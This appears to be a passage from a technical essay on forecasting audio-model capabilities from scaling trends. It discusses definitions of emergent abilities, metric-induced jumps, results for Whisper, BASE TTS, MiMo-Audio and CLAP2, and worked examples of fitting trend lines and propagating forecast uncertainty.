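Many of the scores so far rise gradually with model size. Some teams also report jumps, where a larger model has an ability that a small one lacks, and call such abilities emergent. The difference matters for premise 4, that the trend continues past the largest size measured, because a forecaster can extrapolate a gradual rise but cannot predict a true jump from the scores of small models. However, researchers use "emergent" in three ways, and only one implies that forecasting would fail.

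### Three meanings of "emergent"

The best-known definition of an emergent ability comes from work on text models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if small models lack it and large models have it, and concludes that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating the small models' scores. *BASE TTS* (Łajszczak, Cámbara and colleagues, 2024), an Amazon paper on speech synthesis, cites its finding that scores on a range of tasks stayed low from 10^18 to 10^22 operations of training compute and then rose steeply between 10^22 and 10^24.

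Ma and colleagues instead call Whisper's classification of sounds emergent because nobody trained the model to do it. Chen and colleagues, who built the OWLS recognisers, use the word for abilities that their large models have and their small ones lack, which is Wei and colleagues' definition without its claim about prediction.

Two results show how far these meanings can come apart:

| Result | Did anyone train the model for it? | Do small models lack it? | Is it unpredictable from small models? |
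|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper naming sounds, emotions and music | No | No | No, the average rises at every step |
| OWLS translating out of English | Yes | Yes, for nine of 15 languages | Apparently not, a power law fits the scores |

Whisper Tiny already averages 19.8% with prior matching, against 10.4% for guessing, so this ability is emergent only in Ma and colleagues' sense. Translation in OWLS is emergent only in Chen and colleagues' own sense, because they fitted the BLEU scores with the same kind of power law as the word error rates, BLEU = β × *N*^α. A score rising along such a curve can still pass the level at which a reader starts to understand the output. Chen and colleagues fitted the curve after training all the models, so the fit is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance.

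### How a metric can produce a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many jumps come from how researchers score the models. A model may improve steadily at each small part of a task while researchers count only fully correct answers.

Suppose a model has to produce a ten-word sentence, gets each word right with probability *p*, and makes its errors independently. The chance that the whole sentence is right is *p*^10:

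| Chance of getting each word right | Average number of words right | Chance that the whole sentence is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 0.03 |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.98 | 9.8 | 0.82 |

Raising per-word accuracy from 0.50 to 0.70 adds two correct words per sentence but barely changes the chance of a perfect sentence, shown in the last column. Raising it from 0.70 to 0.90 adds another two, and the chance of a perfect sentence rises twelvefold. A plot of the last column makes the ability look suddenly acquired, although per-word accuracy rose by the same amount in both steps. A small test makes the effect stronger. On 100 sentences, a model with a per-word accuracy of 0.50 would get none entirely right about nine times out of ten, and readers who see a score of zero will probably conclude that the ability is absent.

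Multiple-choice questions have a similar threshold. If a question has two possible answers and the probability a model gives to the right one rises from 0.40 to 0.49 and then to 0.51, its accuracy on that question stays at 0 and then jumps to 1.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on published cases. GPT-3 models seemed to acquire arithmetic suddenly, but the improvement looked gradual when the researchers measured how far each answer was from the correct one, and on a larger test set even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of text tasks, more than 92% of the reported jumps occurred under two measures, exact match and a multiple-choice grade. The researchers also produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough measure.

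Word error rate counts errors word by word, so it behaves like the middle column of the table. If the four models neither dropped nor added words, their error rates would be 50%, 30%, 10% and 2%. Transcription scores are therefore less likely to show artificial jumps than tests that mark a whole answer as right or wrong.

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

People often need the whole answer to be correct. A phone number with nine correct digits out of ten is useless, so a forecaster who cares about usefulness has to predict whole-answer accuracy. A sudden jump in that measure can still be predicted, because anyone who knows the per-word accuracy and the length of the answer can calculate the chance of a perfect one. But the forecast is sensitive to small errors in per-word accuracy. If that accuracy turns out to be 0.93 instead of 0.90, the chance of a perfect ten-word sentence is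 0.48 instead of 0.35.

Wei and colleagues had considered exact-match scoring in their own paper but thought it an incomplete explanation, because they also saw jumps on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get right. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute such jumps to the threshold in multiple-choice scoring. When they rescored these tasks with a measure that uses the model's probabilities, the jumps they examined became gradual.

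Later work found jumps that this kind of rescoring did not remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that on some tasks text models do no better than guessing until their training loss falls below a threshold, even when scored with continuous measures. Models with the same loss got similar scores even if they differed in size and amount of training data, so a large model with too little training could fail to reach the threshold.

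In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) let small models try each problem a very large number of times, which made even tiny success rates measurable. Much of the apparent suddenness disappeared, and they accurately predicted the code-writing score of a 2.4-billion-parameter model before training it. But they also found a case in which improvement sped up as models grew, which the standard formula could not fit. The choice of metric therefore explains many jumps in text models but probably not all. Determining whether it explains a jump in a speech model requires a fine-grained measure and results from several model sizes below the jump.

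### Three versions of a speech synthesiser

Łajszczak and colleagues trained BASE TTS to read text aloud, and claim that abilities emerge as it grows. They wrote 20 difficult sentences for each of seven categories: compound nouns, emotions, foreign words, unusual punctuation, questions, complicated syntax, and "paralinguistics", such as the whisper that "shh" calls for. A linguist rated each reading from 1 (fails) to 3 (natural). In a separate test, listeners rated naturalness from 0 to 100 for two voices:

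| Version | Training speech | Parameters | Naturalness, male voice | Naturalness, female voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,000 hours | 150 million | 61.5 | 68.1 |
| Medium | 10,000 hours | 400 million | 70.5 | 72.0 |
| Large | 100,000 hours | 980 million | 72.2 | 72.3 |

The parameter counts leave out a second network of about 150 million parameters that produces the sound. The linguist's scores for the small version averaged below 1.25 on emotions, foreign words and paralinguistics, and below 1.75 in every category. The medium version averaged at least 1.75 in every category. The large version did a little better than the medium one on everything except compound nouns, where the medium version was close to the maximum. It still averaged only about 2.0 on emotions and paralinguistics. Łajszczak and colleagues place the start of emergence between the small and medium versions.

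This design cannot show whether size was responsible, because each step multiplied the data by ten as well as the parameters by about two and a half. Nobody trained a 150-million-parameter version on 10,000 hours or a 400-million one on 1,000. Some of the improvement may also depend on how the team prepared the text. Automatic transcripts contain few unusual punctuation marks, so the team replaced about half of the transcripts with the original texts, which increased the number of parentheses two-hundredfold. They report that their models then stopped making frequent noises at parentheses and other rare marks.

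The evidence for a jump is also thin. A jump in Wei and colleagues' sense requires scores to stay flat over a range of sizes before they rise, but here the first step is the steepest, and there is no smaller version that could reveal a flat stretch. The linguist's scale cannot go below 1, which hides any differences among very poor readings. On the listeners' finer scale, the gains fell from 9.0 and 3.9 points in the first step to 1.7 and 0.3 in the second, which looks like ordinary diminishing returns. The 0.3-point gain was not statistically significant.

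Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *WavTTS*, varied data and size separately in another speech synthesiser. It imitates a voice from a short recording, with no training on that speaker. They measured how well a recogniser could transcribe the result and how similar the voice was to the original, where 1 would be a perfect match:

| Training speech | Parameters | Word error rate (%) | Voice similarity |
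|---|---|---|---|
| 585 hours | 340 million | 2.16 | 0.35 |
| 585 hours | 673 million | 2.12 | 0.31 |
| 100,000 hours | 340 million | 1.74 | 0.56 |
| 100,000 hours | 673 million | 1.65 | 0.65 |

Doubling the model's size made the imitation slightly worse with 585 hours of training data, but raised similarity by 0.09 with 100,000 hours. The BASE TTS design would compare only the first and last rows, so it would show a gain of 0.30 but not that 0.21 of it came from more data at the smaller size. The larger collection is also more varied, since it contains English and Chinese while the smaller one contains only English.

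### A jump inside one model

*MiMo-Audio* (2025), a technical report by Xiaomi's LLM-Core team, makes a bold claim of emergence in speech. It describes a model built on a 7-billion-parameter text model and trained on more than 100 million hours of speech. During training, the team tested the model with five worked examples in the prompt for general-knowledge questions, and 16 for speech-to-speech translation and voice conversion (repeating a sentence in someone else's voice). Scores were negligible until the model had processed about 0.7 trillion tokens, then surged, continued to rise and levelled off. The team calls this a "GPT-3 moment", after the 2020 OpenAI model that learned many text tasks from examples in its prompt.

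The model had the same number of parameters throughout. Only the amount of training data varied, and compute along with it, so the result is not evidence about the effect of model size. It could help someone forecast the effect of training a model of this size for longer, but not of building a bigger one.

The training schedule suggests a less dramatic explanation for the flat stretch. In the first stage, of 2.6 trillion tokens, the team trained the model to understand speech and scored only its text predictions. They began training the part of the network that generates speech in the second stage, of 5 trillion tokens. All four tests with a reported jump require the model to speak: answering written questions, answering spoken questions, translation and voice conversion. The 0.7 trillion tokens therefore probably count from the start of the second stage, and the scores near zero may come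 from a new component that could not yet produce intelligible speech.

Another example in the report's comparison shows that a model can score zero like this and still know many of the answers. Kimi-Audio's base model answered 67.9% of spoken general-knowledge questions correctly when it replied in text, but scored 0.0% when the questions were in text and it had to reply in speech. A spoken answer scores nothing until a listener can recognise it, which is the same kind of threshold that Schaeffer and colleagues describe. Tracking the word error rate of the generated speech during training would show whether the speech was improving before the scores rose.

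Voice conversion is still emergent in the sense that the base model can do it without having been trained on that task. Showing that the ability changed suddenly would require a finer measure.

### Five audio-text models trained on the same data

In *LAION-AUDIO-XL*, Wijngaard, Förster and colleagues (2026) varied model size and data separately on a much larger scale. They collected 1.48 billion audio clips from public datasets, websites and YouTube, then removed silent clips, duplicates and recordings that also occur in the tests. This left 365 million clips of at most 30 seconds, each with a text description, usually written by another model. They used these clips to train CLAP2, a family of five models of the same type as CLAP. Both the audio and text networks started from random values, so nothing in the scores comes from an existing text model.

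The models have 27, 48, 104, 153 and 340 million parameters. The team trained each on 11 amounts of data, from 1 million to 1,024 million clips. The largest amount took almost three passes through the collection. The main test, MAEB-30, has 18 speech tasks, six music tasks and six tasks involving other sounds. The overall score is the plain average of all 30.

Wijngaard and colleagues plotted error (100 minus the score) against compute, took the best run at each budget, and fitted a curve that levels off at a minimum error, like the scaling law for loss. Each doubling of compute cuts the error by about 3.9%. The largest model has an error of 46.4, and 3.9% of that is 1.8 points. They also give 1.8 points as the average gain per doubling over more than four orders of magnitude of compute, but this calculation applies only to the top of that range.

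As a check, they fitted the curve again without any run above 10^20 operations and used it to predict the five best runs above that limit, which reached about ten times as much compute. The predictions were off by 0.64 points on average. This is some of the best evidence for premise 4 in audio, but it concerns the average of 30 tasks as a function of compute, with developers free to choose the best mix of size and data. The effect of size alone is smaller. These are the scores after 1,024 million clips:

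| Parameters | All 30 tasks | Speech | Music | Other sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 million | 46.2 | 46.0 | 69.2 | 23.9 |
| 48 million | 49.1 | 48.8 | 72.1 | 26.9 |
| 104 million | 51.8 | 52.4 | 74.2 | 27.6 |
| 153 million | 52.3 | 52.4 | 76.1 | 28.1 |
| 340 million | 53.6 | 54.6 | 76.2 | 27.9 |

The average rises at every step, consistent with premise 1. Because larger models use more compute per clip, each step can be expressed as a gain per doubling of compute. The gain is 3.4 points for the first step, 2.4 for the second, and about 1 for each of the last two. Over those last two steps, putting extra compute only into parameters therefore gained roughly half of the 1.8 points per doubling that a good mix of size and data would bring.

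In the fit by Wijngaard and colleagues, the best number of clips grows faster with compute (as *C*^0.583) than the best model size does (as *C*^0.405). These exponents are close to what Manakul and colleagues found for their speech-and-text models. Up to 256 million clips, the two smallest models made the best use of compute. Wijngaard and colleagues call the exponents indicative, because only three of the runs behind the fit had a best choice inside the range of sizes and data they tried. Extending the fit to 10^21 operations gives a model of 180 million parameters trained on 1.8 billion clips, or five passes through the collection. They warn that repeated clips may help less than new ones.

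Limiting training recordings to 30 seconds instead of two minutes improved the score more than either of the last two increases in size. At 256 million clips, a model trained on recordings of up to 30 seconds scored 47.1, while one trained on recordings of up to two minutes scored 43.0 and used 3.5 times as much compute.

#### What the average leaves out

As compute grows, music scores improve from the start, while scores on other sounds stop improving at about 1.5 × 10^19 operations. Speech scores hardly improve below about 10^18 operations and then keep rising to the end of the range. A forecaster who had seen only the small runs would have concluded that compute did little for speech.

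Individual tasks are even more uneven. Only seven of the 30 scores rose at all four increases in size. Five tasks got worse at the first increase, four at the second, 10 at the third and 11 at the last. The overall average still rose each time because the other tasks gained more than these lost.

The average can also hide a jump. When models sorted recordings into groups by the speaker's gender without any labelled examples, they scored 5.6, 8.1, 23.8, 23.6 and 26.5. The near-tripling between 48 and 104 million parameters added only about half a point to the 30-task average. The measure may again be part of the reason for the jump. On another dataset, scores for identifying gender directly rose gradually, from 80.1% to 85.9%, 90.4%, 90.6% and 93.9%.

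#### The two zero-shot tasks

MAEB-30 lists two of its tasks as zero-shot classification. One is RAVDESS, the emotion dataset that Ma and colleagues used for Whisper, and the other is SpeechCommands, which consists of single spoken words:

| Parameters | RAVDESS | SpeechCommands | Average of the two | All 30 tasks | 29 tasks without RAVDESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 million | 28.4 | 91.3 | 59.9 | 46.2 | 46.8 |
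| 48 million | 21.4 | 94.1 | 57.8 | 49.1 | 50.0 |
| 104 million | 32.2 | 95.6 | 63.9 | 51.8 | 52.5 |
| 153 million | 21.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 52.3 | 53.4 |
| 340 million | 39.7 | 97.6 | 68.6 | 53.6 | 54.1 |

The two-task average falls twice, and the 153-million-parameter model does worse than the smallest one. Emotion recognition isn't emergent, because the smallest model already scores 28.4%. Someone who had tested only the two largest models might call it emergent, because the score nearly doubles between them, from 21.0% to 39.7%.

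Chance alone can put a larger model behind a smaller one much more easily on a two-task average than on a 30-task average, because averaging over more tasks cancels more of the luck. Suppose that the true score on each task rises by two points from one model size to the next, and that luck in training shifts each score independently with a standard deviation of five points. The difference between two models on the average of *n* tasks then has a standard deviation of 5 × √(2/*n*), which is 5.0 points for two tasks and 1.3 for 30. The larger model would score lower about one time in three on two tasks, and about one time in 16 on 30.

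In CLAP2, most of the change comes from RAVDESS, whose score moves by 7 to 19 points at each step, enough to distort even the 30-task average. Without RAVDESS, the average rises by 3.2, 2.5, 0.9 and 0.7 points, so the gains shrink at each step. With RAVDESS included, the last gain is 1.3 points, about half of which comes from that task, and it is larger than the gain before it (0.5).

The drops at 153 million parameters could still reflect something real about that model. Both zero-shot tasks fell together, which would be less likely if each drop were independent chance, and the model also scores slightly below the 104-million one on two other benchmarks, HEAR (81.4 against 81.8) and MSEB (29.4 against 29.8). But the table has only one training run per size, so it can't separate the effect of size from variation between runs. When Wijngaard and colleagues compared long and short descriptions,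 they attributed a 0.6-point difference in the 30-task average to variation between runs, and going from 104 to 153 million parameters raised that average by only 0.5 points. Label wording is another source of error, since it alone changed Whisper's accuracy on RAVDESS by 21 points.

Across all their runs, Wijngaard and colleagues found that zero-shot classification improves well with compute, so the drops do not show that making models larger harms it. Two tasks, one close to its maximum score and the other very unstable, are not enough to determine whether it does. Training each size several times from different random starting values would show how much of the rise and fall is chance, and testing on a few dozen zero-shot tasks would show whether the remaining pattern holds beyond emotional voices.

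## Fitting a trend line to four or five model sizes

Ma and colleagues suggest that larger recognisers will do better, based on scores for a handful of sizes, as is the case in most reports of size trends in speech. They plotted average accuracy against size but fitted no curve. The fits below are new calculations from their published scores. They use the eight-dataset averages with prior matching for the multilingual Whisper models from Tiny to Medium, and leave out the Large models so that they can be used to test the fits.

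### A straight line through four Whisper models

The simplest trend is a line on which accuracy rises by a fixed number of points each time the parameter count *N* grows tenfold:

accuracy = *c* + *m* × log₁₀ *N*

Least squares, the usual fitting method, chooses the height *c* and the slope *m* that make the sum of the squared gaps between the line and the scores as small as possible. The calculation needs each model's distance from the average size and from the average score:

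| Model | log₁₀ *N* | Accuracy (%) | Log minus its mean | Accuracy minus its mean | Product of the two | Square of the log distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 7.5911 | 19.8 | −0.5923 | −11.7 | 6.930 | 0.3509 |
| Base | 7.8692 | 24.9 | −0.3142 | −6.6 | 2.074 | 0.0987 |
| Small | 8.3874 | 37.2 | 0.2040 | 5.7 | 1.163 | 0.0416 |
| Medium | 8.8859 | 44.1 | 0.7025 | 12.6 | 8.852 | 0.4935 |
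| Mean or sum | 8.1834 | 31.5 | | | 19.019 | 0.9847 |

The slope is 19.019 / 0.9847, or 19.3 points per tenfold increase in size. The line passes through the two means, so its equation is:

accuracy = 31.5 + 19.3 × (log₁₀ *N* − 8.183)

The trend line misses the four scores by 0.26, 0.53, 1.76 and 0.97 points, and the squares of these misses add up to 4.39. The squared distances of the scores from their mean add up to 371.7. *R*², the share of the variation in the scores that the line accounts for, is therefore 1 − 4.39 / 371.7 = 0.988.

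The Large models have 1.55 billion parameters. The logarithm of that number is 9.190, which is 1.007 above the mean, so the line gives them an accuracy of 31.5 + 19.3 × 1.007 = 50.9%.

A prediction interval puts a margin around that figure. The typical miss is √(4.39 / 2) = 1.48 points. The divisor is 2 and not 4 because choosing the height and the slope has used up two of the four points. For a new model at the Large size, the standard error is

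1.48 × √(1 + 1/4 + 1.007² / 0.9847) = 2.24 points

Under the root, the 1 stands for the new model's scatter around the line, the 1/4 for uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope, which grows with distance from the middle of the data. A 95% interval multiplies the standard error by a number that depends on the degrees of freedom, which are the number of data points minus two. With two degrees of freedom the multiplier is 4.30, and with a hundred it would be 1.98. The margin is 4.30 × 2.24 = 9.6 percentage points, and the interval runs from about 41% to 61%.

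Whisper large-v1 scored 45.5% and large-v2 scored 48.2%, both below the line but inside the interval, which is easy to fall inside because it is 19 points wide. Large-v3 scored 34.3%, 7 points below the interval's lower end. Guessing that Large would match Medium's 44.1% would have missed large-v1 by 1.4 points, compared with 5.4 for the line. That guess is also closer than the line for large-v3, but not for large-v2.

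### What the interval takes for granted

The 95% holds only if the true trend is a straight line all the way to the new size. The formula doesn't allow for a bend in the curve, and the scores suggest there may be one. The gain per tenfold increase in size is 18.3 points from Tiny to Base, 23.7 from Base to Small, 13.8 from Small to Medium and 4.6 from Medium to large-v1.

The formula also assumes that the four residuals are independent draws from one normal distribution. All the models classified the same clips with the same label sentences, so a wording that suits the larger models would tilt the whole line without showing up in the residuals. The fit leaves only two degrees of freedom, too few to check whether the residuals are normally distributed. The slope alone has a 95% interval of about 13 to 26 points.

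The new model must also be trained in the same way as the old ones. Large-v1 roughly meets this condition, but OpenAI trained large-v2 for longer and large-v3 on different audio. The English-only models show how much a trend depends on training. They come in the same four sizes, and a line through their averages has a slope of 13.2 points and an *R*² of 0.97. The line predicts 43.7% at the Large size, compared with 50.9% for the multilingual line. There is no English-only Large model to test the 43.7% prediction.

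The scoring method matters in the same way. Without correction for label bias, the multilingual averages give a slope of 10.4 points and a forecast of 29.6% for Large, with an interval from 16% to 43%. All three Large models fall inside the interval, including large-v3 at 19.6%, but it is wide enough to include almost any score a forecaster could have thought plausible.

Even with hundreds of runs, a confidence interval can be far too narrow, as happened with the Chinchilla law, the best-known scaling law for text models. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models to find out how developers should divide compute between model size and training data. They reported that the best model size grows with compute raised to a power between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the runs from the position and colour of the dots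 in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They got a power of 0.51, with an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, fifty times the reported width. Intervals shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so the reported one would have required about 50² × 240 = 600,000 runs.

The cause was a software setting that made the fitting program average the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. The resulting numbers were so small that the program stopped searching early, close to its starting values. It also stopped early on each resampled version of the data, which made the answers look far more consistent than they were. The published paper also rounded one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which added further bias. The published formula implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, whereas the refit gave about 20, the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues had chosen for their Chinchilla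 model using two other methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later confirmed that the practical advice was sound, but the interval and the constants, which a forecaster would extrapolate from, were wrong. Even after the refit, one of the five constants had an estimate of 2,085 and a standard error of 1,293.

### Five curves through the same points

Accuracy can be fitted with curves other than a straight line. A logistic curve is S-shaped and stays between 0% and 100%. Fitting one means drawing a straight line through the logarithms of the odds, accuracy / (100 − accuracy). Another option is a power law in the error, which Chen and colleagues fitted to word error rates in OWLS. The power law can include a floor, as the law for loss does. If 30% of the clips are beyond any model of this kind, the error has a floor of 30%, and accuracy can approach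 70% but never pass it.

Each of these curves has two constants, apart from the floors, which are set by hand here. Fitted to the same four Whisper scores, they give the following accuracies in per cent. *R*² refers to the accuracy scores in every row:

| Curve | Highest possible accuracy | *R*² | At 1.55 billion | At 15.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law in error, floor of 45% | 55 | 0.985 | 46.6 | 51.7 |
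| Power law in error, floor of 30% | 70 | 0.994 | 48.1 | 57.0 |
| Power law in error, no floor | 100 | 0.994 | 49.2 | 61.9 |
| Straight line in accuracy | No limit | 0.988 | 50.9 | 70.3 |
| Logistic | 100 | 0.976 | 52.7 | 73.5 |

The curves look almost the same on a chart of the four points. They differ by 6 percentage points at the Large size and by 22 at ten times that size. In the bottom row, the larger model gets nearly three quarters of the clips right, while in the top row accuracy has almost stopped improving. The straight line's 95% interval at 15.5 billion parameters runs from 56% to 85%, which excludes the top row's figure.

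A good fit is not enough to choose between the curves. Two of the power laws share an *R*² of 0.994, but their forecasts are 5 points apart. The curve with a floor of 45% has a lower *R*² than the straight line but comes closer to both large-v1 and large-v2. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws in *(Mis)Fitting* and found that many researchers take logarithms and then fit a straight line, as in the power-law rows. They advise against this because the logarithm exaggerates errors where the values are small.

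The same ambiguity turns up in work with far more data. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) used the standard procedure to fit the usual five-constant loss formula to each of four published sets of training runs, and searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well. It then extended these curves to 300 times the largest compute in the runs. The compute needed to reach the same loss differed between the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set.

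Part of that spread arises because the standard procedure stopped short of the best possible fit, but better fitting does not remove the rest. In an artificial example, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves within 1% of the best possible fit that differed by a factor of 75. They propose reporting the whole range of forecasts. Their program divides the possible values of the constants into boxes, discards every box that provably cannot contain a good fit, and computes the highest and lowest forecast from what remains. They could do this with full guarantees for a formula with three constants, but a formula with five required too much computation at the precision they needed.

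A high *R*² does not guarantee accurate predictions outside the range of the data. *Skaling* (2026), which proposes its own loss formula, compares several formulas inside and outside that range. On one set of runs, two variants of the Chinchilla formula both had an *R*² of 0.995, but far outside the range their errors were 2.46 and 0.79.

### Adding a fifth size

A forecaster with the Large scores would naturally add one to the fit, and the straight line depends on which of the three it is:

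| Fifth point | Its accuracy (%) | Slope | *R*² | Line at 15.5 billion | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 19.3 | 0.988 | 70.3 | 56 to 85 |
| Large-v1 | 45.5 | 16.9 | 0.967 | 64.8 | 51 to 78 |
| Large-v2 | 48.2 | 18.1 | 0.987 | 67.5 | 59 to 76 |
| Large-v3 | 34.3 | 11.8 | 0.667 | 53.4 | 18 to 89 |

The Large model is the last point on the line and has the most leverage. Each point of accuracy it gains or loses moves the forecast at 15.5 billion parameters by one point. Adding large-v2 narrows the forecast's interval from 29 points to 17, even though it was trained for longer. Large-v3 widens the interval to 71 points, which reflects how badly one line fits five models with different training recipes.

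Removing a point has similar effects. A line through Tiny, Base and Small alone has a slope of 22.1 and predicts 54.7% at the Large size, 9 percentage points above large-v1's score. Li and colleagues saw the same sensitivity in text models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters. When they refitted their scaling law using only models of up to about 100 million parameters, its recommended ratio of data to parameters changed greatly.

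In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) give the most direct answer to how many models are enough. They collected training records for 485 text models in more than 40 families, fitted the standard loss formula to the smaller models in each family, and checked its forecasts against the largest ones. They advise that "5 models is a safe bet" and that adding more, which can be small, would make the result more robust. The best forecasts were typically within 4% of the actual loss. Assuming that the largest model would be no better than the best smaller one gave an average error of 18%, so fitting a curve clearly helped for loss, unlike for the Whisper scores.

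Five Whisper sizes would not meet this standard, even though the number of models matches. Choshen and colleagues used the loss at many points during each training run, and their forecasts were much worse when they used only the end of training. Ma and colleagues have one score per size, taken from the finished model. Choshen and colleagues were also forecasting loss, not accuracy on a new task.

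How far a scaling law could extrapolate varied between model families. In Pythia, a family of text models, forecasts were still reliable for a model 34 times larger than those in the fit. For GPT-3, Gopher and OPT, the four smallest models were enough to predict the largest to within 10%. But when Choshen and colleagues borrowed the constants for size from another study and fitted only the remaining constants, their forecasts for the 175-billion-parameter OPT were off by 37% using models of up to 8.7 billion parameters, 25% using models of up to 13 billion and 15% using models of up to 30 billion. The same method worked well for OLMo, where records from 1-billion-parameter models predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 1%. A forecaster would not know in advance whether a new family will behave like OPT or OLMo.

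Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers and found no consensus on how far beyond the data a scaling law stays accurate. Most of the papers did not report testing their laws in any meaningful way, and only 13 trained any model above 2 billion parameters. Where papers stated the number of points in a fit, it ranged from four to several hundred and was mostly below 50, so the Whisper line is at the very bottom of the range.

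#### One training run per size

Choshen and colleagues estimated that the loss varies by up to about 4% between training runs of the same text model. They found that a single odd model, such as the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, can spoil a fit, and that leaving out models one at a time did not reveal which one was responsible. They recommend training more models of different sizes instead of repeating each size, so that every run adds information about both the effect of size and the variation between runs.

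Nobody has published repeated training runs of Whisper, so how much its scores would vary between runs is unknown. If retraining shifted each of the four averages by a standard deviation of 3 points, the line's value would have a standard deviation of 3.4 points at the Large size and about 6 points at 15.5 billion parameters. The interval includes this variation only to the extent that it moves scores off the line. If chance shifts the four scores but leaves them close to a line, the interval will be narrow even though the slope is wrong.

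Training settings cause a similar problem, because the best settings change with model size. Li and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models trained at their individual best learning rates and to models that all shared one rate. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the parameters. The laws fitted to the two sets of models differed dramatically.

### Floors and ceilings in an average

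The straight line falls to 10.4%, the average score for guessing, at about 12 million parameters and reaches 100% at about 540 billion. It is wrong beyond these points, because models with fewer than 12 million parameters would not score steadily worse than guessing and no model can score above 100%.

The true ceiling for the average is probably well below 100%, because the average includes tasks that Whisper hardly learns. If a larger model scored 100% on six of the datasets but stayed at large-v2's 28.8% on CREMA-D and 17.3% on LibriCount, its average would be 80.8%, which the line passes at about 54 billion parameters. Tasks with scores near their floor also flatten the trend among the smaller models, so the slope of the average reflects both datasets that have not started to improve and datasets, such as Vocal Sound, that have little room left to improve.

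*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) forecasts benchmark accuracy with a method that accounts for the floor. It tests each model with hints of varying strength and fits one S-shaped curve with a floor to all the results, as a function of model scale and hint level. To forecast a larger model, it fits the curve to the smallest models in a family and reads off the larger model's accuracy with no hint. The hints provide several measurements per model, unlike a plain fit to four sizes, though they add no training runs. The curve fits the benchmark scores well, but it is unclear whether hints would work the same way for Whisper's sound labels.

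### Sizes that nobody published

A fit can use only the models that developers chose to release. If developers withhold a large model that does no better than a smaller one, the released models will show a rising trend even where size has little effect.

Wijngaard and colleagues published every size of their CLAP2 models, so their results show how much selective release can improve the fit of a trend line. A line through the five models' average scores on the two zero-shot tasks has a slope of 6.7 points per tenfold increase in size and an *R*² of 0.34. If they had released only the models that beat every smaller one, the line would have run through three averages (59.9, 63.9 and 68.6), with a slope of 7.9 and an *R*² of 0.993.

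Leaving out models that fall far from the trend line barely changes its slope, but it removes the scatter, which is the evidence that the next model could well do worse. Anyone who fits a line through the Whisper sizes is assuming that OpenAI did not select them in this way.

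## From a size trend to a forecast of capability

The line through the Whisper sizes gives an accuracy for a model of a given size. A forecaster usually wants to know something else, such as whether recognisers will reliably pick out sirens in street noise by the end of 2028. To answer that from the line, the forecaster has to estimate how large the 2028 model will be, how much accuracy an increase in size brings, and how well test scores predict performance in everyday use. Each estimate adds its own error to the forecast.

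### Combining an uncertain size with an uncertain slope

Size and slope go into one formula:

future score = present score + slope × log₁₀(future size / present size)

Suppose the largest model in a family has 1 billion parameters and averages 50% accuracy on sound tasks that nobody trained it for. The forecaster's best guess is that the developer will have a 10-billion-parameter model by the end of 2028, and that accuracy rises by 15 percentage points per tenfold increase in size. The forecast is therefore 50 + 15 = 65%.

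The size could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If that range is a 90% interval, the logarithm of the size has a standard deviation of 0.29, because log₁₀ 3 is 0.477 and a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side. Let the slope have a standard deviation of 4 points. If the two errors are independent, the variance of the forecast is

(15 × 0.29)² + (1 × 4)² + (0.29 × 4)² = 18.92 + 16.00 + 1.35 = 36.27

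and its square root, the standard deviation, is 6.0 points.

The calculation still assumes that the developer will train the new model in the same way as the old ones. The three versions of Whisper Large, which are all the same size, give an idea of what a change of training can do. Their prior-matched averages have a standard deviation of 7.4 points. Adding that as a third independent error gives the last row:

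| Uncertain quantities | Standard deviation (points) | 90% interval (%) | Chance of scoring at least 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 4.0 | 58 to 72 | 11% |
| Size | 4.4 | 58 to 72 | 13% |
| Slope and size | 6.0 | 55 to 75 | 20% |
| Slope, size and training | 9.5 | 49 to 81 | 30% |

The full interval starts just below the family's current score. Training accounts for 60% of the variance, more than size and slope together. Because 70% lies above the central estimate, the chance of passing it grows as the forecast gets less certain, so a forecaster who ignores a source of error also understates the chance of a strong result.

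Uncertainty in the slope matters more as the forecast extrapolates further. For a 100-billion-parameter model, it would contribute 8 points, while uncertainty in the size would still contribute only 4.4. The two errors are probably not independent either, since a developer who sees steep gains from size has more reason to build a large model. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, the combined standard deviation for the shorter extrapolation rises from 6.0 to 7.3 points.

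### From a test score to something useful

Imagine a phone app that alerts deaf people to sirens. On a test in which half the clips contain a siren, its model catches 90% of the sirens and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other clips, so its accuracy is 92.5%. On a real street, perhaps one clip in 200 contains a siren. Out of 10,000 street clips, 50 would contain one, and the app would catch 45 of them but raise about 498 false alarms. Only 8% of its alerts would be real, so most people would soon switch it off.

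For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.45%, which would raise accuracy on the balanced test from 92.5% to 94.8%. That gain of 2.3 points would turn an app that people would switch off into one they might keep, but the forecast in the example has an interval more than 30 points wide. The forecaster would have to predict the two kinds of error separately and know how common sirens are where people use the app.

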